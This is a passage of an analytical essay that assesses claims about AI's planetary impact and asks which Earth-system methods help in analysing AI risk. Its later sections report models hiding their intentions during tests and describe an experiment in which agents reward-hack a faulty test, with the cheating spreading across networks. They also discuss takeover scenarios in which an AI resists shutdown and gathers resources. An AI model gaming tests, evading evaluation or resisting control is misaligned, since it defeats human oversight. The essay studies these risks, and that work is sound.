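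Their equation doesn't reflect the concession, because it has no term for greenhouse gases. It sets the imbalance equal to humanity's existing waste heat plus AI's waste heat, minus the waste heat that AI helps to save. The world used 514 exajoules of energy in 2015. Even if all of it became heat, it would be only about 2% of the imbalance, so the equation balances only if people use about 40 times as much energy as they did then. To shorten the countdown from 6.5 years to five through heat alone, computers would have to release about 13 times the world's 2015 energy use every year.

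The countdown is also too short. Zhu and Zhu's figures imply warming of 0.046 °C a year (2.19 × 10²² divided by 4.76 × 10²³). Gaffney and Steffen used a rate of 0.017 °C a year for the 45 years before their paper. Warming has sped up since, but recent estimates are still only around 0.03 °C a year, which would make the countdown about ten years. Part of the difference is probably heat that sinks into the deep ocean, where it does little to warm the surface for a long time. A warmer planet also radiates more heat to space, so the imbalance stays constant only if something, mainly rising greenhouse gases, keeps pushing it up. A constant imbalance is therefore not quite the neutral baseline that Zhu and Zhu assume.

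Passing 1.5 °C of warming is less final than Zhu and Zhu suggest, because the temperature can come back down. They expect ecosystems to collapse irreversibly once warming passes that level. In the IEA's most ambitious scenario, as Evans describes it, warming reaches 1.7 °C, stays above 1.5 °C for decades and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. Much could still be lost for good in the meantime.

Heat from data centres would eventually become significant if their electricity use kept growing exponentially. If it grew by 50% a year from its 2025 level, the heat would reach 1% of Earth's current energy imbalance in about 12 years and equal it in about 23. But after only 14 years, data centres would be using as much energy as the whole world did in 2015, and the power stations, mines and emissions needed to supply them would have changed the planet well before the heat did. The same applies to energy use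 in general. If world energy use kept growing at its post-1950 rate, its heat would match today's imbalance in roughly 150 years.

AI would be an odd subject for a planetary boundary because the nine existing boundaries cover Earth-system processes, whereas AI, like farming or making cement, is an activity that affects several of those processes. The climate boundary already covers data centres' carbon dioxide. Zhu and Zhu's boundary would count some of that carbon again, because it would weigh AI's heat against the waste AI prevents and AI's influence on the greenhouse effect.

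### Efficiency and rebound

Zhu and Zhu's claim that AI could affect the Earth system more through the rest of the economy than through its own machines is better supported. Gaffney and colleagues make this case more carefully. They start from the fact that the present economy is destabilising the Earth system. Companies are building AI into that economy, where it can make almost every sector more productive and perhaps speed up research. Unless what the economy produces changes, higher productivity will cause more of the same damage. For example, oil companies can use AI to extract more fuel, and advertisers can use it to sell more goods.

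Efficiency doesn't necessarily prevent this, because people may use more of something when efficiency makes it cheaper, which is called the rebound effect. If the energy needed for one AI task halves and people respond by running three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). When the extra use outweighs the saving, as it does here, economists call it the Jevons paradox. If the number of tasks had less than doubled, total use would have fallen.

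AI's recent history looks like an extreme case of use growing faster than efficiency. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Very roughly, they must have done at least 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the earlier kind. The big AI providers reported only three times as many active users. Heavier tasks probably explain much of the rest, since making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

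Only some of that growth is rebound, though. Many people started using agents because agents had become useful, and would have done so at a higher price. To measure rebound, researchers would have to know how much people would have used AI if it had improved without getting cheaper, which nobody can observe directly.

Gaffney and colleagues write as if the Jevons paradox were the usual result of technical progress, which is too strong. Suppose AI cuts the energy a steelworks needs per tonne by 10%. Output would have to rise by 11% to cancel the saving. If energy makes up 30% of the works' costs, its steel gets about 3% cheaper, which is unlikely to make buyers order 11% more. Rebound would offset only part of the saving. Self-driving cars, which Gaffney and colleagues also mention, are more worrying. They save the driver's time as well as fuel, so people may accept longer commutes, and some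 cars will drive around empty.

The hopeful case depends on savings like those at the steelworks. AI already helps grid operators forecast supply and demand, and it can help farmers apply fertiliser more precisely. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030. But it also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. The increase is fairly modest because most of the growth would be in office work and in rich countries, where extra income adds less to energy use.

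Together, these estimates put the world's energy use in 2035 between about 2% lower and 4% higher. The savings from AI and the extra demand from AI-led growth could each easily exceed the data centres' own consumption. This supports Gaffney and colleagues' main point, but the IEA's estimates don't show whether AI will raise or lower energy use overall. There is some reason to lean towards the higher end of the range, because firms will pursue AI-led growth for profit, whereas the full 3% saving depends on removing barriers that the IEA found to be widespread. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The agency also thinks energy policy and energy technology will affect demand much more than AI-led growth will.

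### Can anyone measure Earth alignment?

Gaffney and colleagues propose a principle to push the indirect effects in the right direction. Earth alignment means developing and using AI so as to promote the stability of the Earth system. It asks for more than avoiding harm, since AI should actively help to cut emissions and restore nature. A system can be strongly aligned, weakly aligned or misaligned, and to be strongly aligned it must meet three criteria over its whole life:

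- It speeds up the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least doesn't obstruct it.
- It gives fair access to AI tools for sustainability and avoids concentrating power.
- It supports social cohesion, trust and reliable information.

The last two are there because countries have to agree on how to protect the planet, and unequal or distrustful societies find that harder.

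Auditors could check part of the sustainability criterion today, given honest reporting of electricity, water and emissions. Gaffney and colleagues want governments to make such reporting compulsory. The indirect part is much harder to check. If an oil company uses AI to get more out of an old field, the extra barrels are easy to count, but some will replace oil that another company would have sold. The clause about not obstructing is also easy to satisfy, since a chatbot that ran on wind power and did nothing for sustainability could probably pass.

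Concentration of power has some usable indicators. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the IEA reports that five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production. But there is no set threshold above which a share is too large. To assess trust, Gaffney and colleagues suggest measuring people's access to reliable data and evaluating misinformation on AI-driven platforms. Surveys can track trust, but it would be very difficult to separate AI's influence from that of a recession or a bad government.

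The criteria can also conflict. Cheap AI for everyone would serve fair access but could raise energy use by encouraging more use. Gaffney and colleagues don't say how to weigh the criteria, so two honest assessors could rate the same system differently. That is tolerable in a principle meant to guide decisions, but it would cause trouble if regulators used the principle to classify AI systems as high-risk, one of the uses the commentary proposes.

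One of their demands is precise enough to test now: the expansion of AI must not compromise absolute cuts in the carbon footprint of its operations, however efficient each task becomes. The industry as a whole is not meeting this demand, because data-centre emissions are on course to rise by 70% by 2030.

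## Which Earth-system methods help in analysing AI risk

The methods Earth scientists use to study human pressure on the planet may also help in estimating how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or escape human control, even though AI has had little direct effect on the Earth system so far. Four of these methods have obvious counterparts in the study of AI: comparing a change with its natural background, limiting something measurable, looking for changes that reinforce themselves, and tracing how one system disturbs another. The reasoning behind these methods usually carries over well, but the evidence is often weaker because AI researchers still have to guess at the kinds of things Earth scientists can measure.

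### Comparison with a natural baseline

The Anthropocene equation rested on comparing the natural rate of temperature change with the current rate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly compared natural risks with the risk from AI. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects, in the next hundred years. His estimate was about 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and about 1 in 10, or 1,000 times higher, for AI whose goals conflict with ours.

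Some data support Ord's estimate of natural risk. Genetically modern humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in ten trillion. At 1 in 1,000 per century it would be 5%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 74%. Our survival therefore rules out a high natural risk, but it can't distinguish well between low ones. It is also slightly suspect as evidence, because we could only observe a history in which we survived. Evidence from other species avoids that problem. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which suggests a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, much like Ord's figure.

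Nothing comparable supports the AI figure. Ord offered it as a judgement that could easily be three times too high or too low, and other experts' estimates differ by far more than that. *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, an article by Rollo for a group that campaigns against economic growth, collects estimates of the risk of extinction or catastrophe from AI that range from near zero (Yann LeCun) through 20% (Yoshua Bengio) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord saw changes in both directions. Language models trained on human writing seemed a better starting point than the game-playing systems of a few years earlier, but companies had begun to race each other.

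Even if Ord's estimate for AI were a hundred times too high, the risk from AI would still be ten times the risk from nature. For anyone who thinks the risk from AI is at least 1 in 1,000, that is a decent argument for spending more on AI safety than on asteroid defence, though it doesn't help much in deciding how to spend the money.

### Limits on a measured variable

The planetary boundary for climate includes a limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. The level was about 280 before industrialisation and is now above 420. Physicists know what the gas does, and a standard approximation for the extra heat it traps is

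ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre

where C is the concentration and C₀ its pre-industrial value. At 350 parts per million this gives 1.2 watts, and at 420 it gives 2.2. The answer is the same whoever burned the coal and in whatever decade. Scientists still have to judge how much danger is acceptable before they can draw the line, but they don't have to guess what crossing it does to the planet's heat.

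AI law has limits that look similar. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Training computation is convenient to regulate because developers can measure it and can predict it before training.

Developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computing every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. Three years at that pace is 4.5 halvings, so a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need only about 4.4 × 10²³, far below the European threshold. It is as if a tonne of carbon dioxide warmed the planet 23 times as much as it did three years ago. Measuring training computing also misses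 gains made after training, since a finished model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer or in many copies.

The European Commission can change the computing threshold, but lowering it would also include more harmless models. No computing threshold can separate a dangerous model from a harmless one that used the same amount of computing. A threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to inspect, but it doesn't mark the edge of a safe zone, as a planetary boundary is meant to.

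Lawmakers could instead set limits on the capabilities models show in tests, which are closer to the danger. But as Rollo points out, recent models sometimes recognise a test and hide their intentions during it. Carbon dioxide measurements don't have this problem, because measuring the gas doesn't change how it behaves.

### Feedback and tipping points

When the planet warms, ice melts and uncovers darker land or water, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more warming. If each degree of warming leads to another 0.3 degrees, that 0.3 leads to another 0.09, and so on, then one degree of initial warming becomes 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 degrees. The warming would grow without limit only if each degree caused at least one more. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which reinforcing changes of this kind carry a system into a different state, even if the original push stops.

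Bernardini, Bertolami and Francisco (2022), in *Chaotic Behaviour of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, model the Earth as a ball in a landscape of valleys. Human pressure opens a deeper and hotter valley, "Hothouse Earth", towards which the ball then rolls. They also assume that a human pressure, h, grows in yearly steps towards a limit set by α:

h(next year) = r × h × (1 − h/α)

While h is small, r is the factor by which it grows each year. If r is between 1 and 3, the pressure settles at a single level. Just above 3 it swings between two levels, and at higher values it becomes chaotic, so nobody could predict the corresponding temperature.

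They suggest estimating r from data on human activity, which is easy to try. For world energy use during the Great Acceleration, r was about 1.03, far below the chaotic range. For AI computing capacity, it has been about 3.3. At that value, the model predicts that AI will overshoot its limit and then swing up and down, which would look like a boom and bust in data centres. This prediction shouldn't be taken very literally, because the swings come from the model's yearly steps. If growth responds continuously to the limit, the same equation predicts a smooth levelling off.

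The feedback that worries AI researchers most is AI that speeds up AI research, also known as recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that it could lead to an "intelligence explosion". Whether it would depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If A is AI's ability and c is a constant, a simple version is

dA/dt = c × Aᵖ

If p is 1, ability grows by a steady percentage. If p is between 0 and 1, AI still helps to improve itself, but the percentage falls because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The percentage keeps rising only if p is above 1, as in the hyperbola that Nielsen fitted to population. So AI can contribute a great deal to its own development without an explosion.

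The evidence from Google DeepMind fits that possibility. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is the lab's October safety report on one of its models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of ability had risen steadily, and it attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and investment. The lab was already using AI very heavily. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

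The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he stopped short of saying the loop runs on its own. His remark is compatible with the measured trend, which showed no acceleration, because AI can be a major factor in progress that continues at its old rate, for example if the work is getting harder. Things may also have changed between the earlier statement and his, since the lab released four models between 13 October and 18 November. But a chief executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

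The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback. If coding took 30% of a research project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would still take 70% as long as before. A better measure would be how long a whole research project takes with the amount of computing held fixed.

Climate scientists can also study examples of tipping in past climates, whereas AI researchers have no earlier intelligence explosion to learn from. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which can serve as a warning. This method doesn't work for AI research, which has no resting state to recover to.

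### Interaction between systems

Two pressures on the planet can do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Bernardini and colleagues write the total for two of them as

H = h₁ + h₂ + g₁₂h₁h₂

where g₁₂ is the strength of the interaction. For carbon dioxide and ocean acidity, they cite earlier work that put the extra term at around 10% of the separate contributions.

Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to society in *Evolution of the polycrisis*. They identify 14 "Anthropocene traps", which are developments that began as useful adaptations, harm or may come to harm people worldwide, and are hard to escape. Examples include nuclear weapons, overconsumption, misinformation and "technological autonomy", in which people come to rely on automated systems that stop serving human needs. In the researchers' view, this last trap is at a fairly early stage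 but growing, and it would be hard to escape because people rarely uninvent a technology.

They then asked whether each trap makes each of the others better or worse, which gave 14 × 13 = 182 pairs. The first trap reinforces the second in 45% of the pairs and dampens it in only 3%. Technological autonomy makes eight other traps worse, a number matched only by international division, short-termism and overconsumption.

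These numbers are less reliable than they look. Three authors scored the pairs by judgement, and the counts give equal weight to slight and huge influences. People who set out to list traps will also tend to find things that make each other worse. A list of the modern world's stabilising forces would presumably have produced much more dampening. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment a first step, and it's best used as a list of connections worth measuring.

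Researchers can measure some connections between AI systems directly by building a small network of AI agents and observing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The cheating rate rose by about 40% a round, from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

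Some of that gap could have another cause. For instance, agents also saw honest code fail, which alone raised cheating from zero to 14% in a separate experiment. But Vaid also ran tests in small teams that varied what agents saw. In those tests, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

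These measurements are much better evidence than a table of opinions, but they don't carry over from one setting to another as a law of chemistry does. The networks all ran on a single OpenAI model. In the team tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Unlike ocean acidity, cheating can also respond to a warning. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%, and on a second problem no agent cheated. The next model could be better or worse, so researchers would have to repeat the measurements for each one.

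### Slow collapse and sudden takeover

How useful these methods are depends a lot on the kind of catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, and the usual example is a superintelligence that takes over the world's resources in pursuit of some goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

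Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and lost rights have left people poor and distrustful. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to respond together and drift into war. Earth-system methods suit this scenario well because its many causes can be measured separately but interact, and the danger lies in a threshold that none of them would cross alone. She therefore wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

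An obvious objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That shows that trouble now spreads faster and further, but not that recovery is impossible, and most economies did recover from COVID-19. The hypothesis depends heavily on collapse being "unrecoverable", which is the part with the least support.

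Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, combined two lines of research into one framework and used the global phosphorus cycle as an example. They observed that research on planetary boundaries contains a lot about the state of the environment but little about how crossing a boundary affects people, while research on global catastrophes lacks a precise definition of a global catastrophe. The same approach would help in analysing AI risk. Someone who monitors distrust or unemployment caused by AI would need to estimate how likely each is to pass a critical level, and how likely civilisation is to fail to recover if it does. At present nobody can estimate the second probability with much confidence.

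The more serious objection, from people who worry about decisive catastrophe, is that Earth-system methods deal with things that don't plan. A capable AI that pursues a goal may look for ways around whatever people do to stop it, which a melting ice sheet can't do. Almost any goal gives such an AI a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. In Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive case, more computing power makes the system better at getting still more, and nothing in the system itself checks the process. Past measurements would be a poor guide to its future behaviour, because it could behave well until behaving badly was likely to work. Game theory and computer security, which assume an opponent who adapts, seem better suited to this problem than climate science.

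A supporter of the accumulative view can reply that gradual damage also weakens society's defences against a sudden event. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI attempts a takeover and a 20% chance that society fails to stop the attempt. The overall risk is then 1%. If years of distrust and careless automation double the chance of failure to 40%, the overall risk rises to 2%, even though the AI is no more capable or hostile. Vaid's results suggest one way this could happen. If a company relied on agents to check each other's work, bad habits might spread among the checkers.

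The reply is good for systems that people have some chance of stopping. It is much weaker for a superintelligence that would win anyway, because the chance of failure is already close to 100% and can hardly rise. So the case for applying Earth-system methods to sudden takeover depends on how capable one expects the first dangerous systems to be.

Earth scientists also deal with active agents more than the objection implies, because their subject includes people. Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says that air molecules obey known laws but "people are the greatest uncertainty in climate change." Climate scientists mostly run their models for several scenarios, with high and low emissions, and report what follows from each instead of trying to predict what people will do. AI researchers could likewise ask how society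 would cope with an AI of a given ability and hostility, without claiming to know how likely such an AI is.

Katzenstein separates risk, where one can calculate the odds, from deeper uncertainty, where one can't, and finds both in climate change and AI. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman's warning against precise forecasts of climate damage: "It's not the median values that are gonna kill us." Weitzman was concerned with fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If a disaster ten times as bad is a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much to the expected damage, and if one a hundred times as bad is 1/25 as likely, it adds four times as much. Planning for the most likely outcome would then miss most of the expected damage.

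That argument applies to AI at least as strongly. But while climate scientists can use physics and past climates to estimate roughly how fat the tail is, the shape of the tail for AI is a matter of opinion. The argument can therefore justify almost any amount of precaution, depending on whose opinion one uses.
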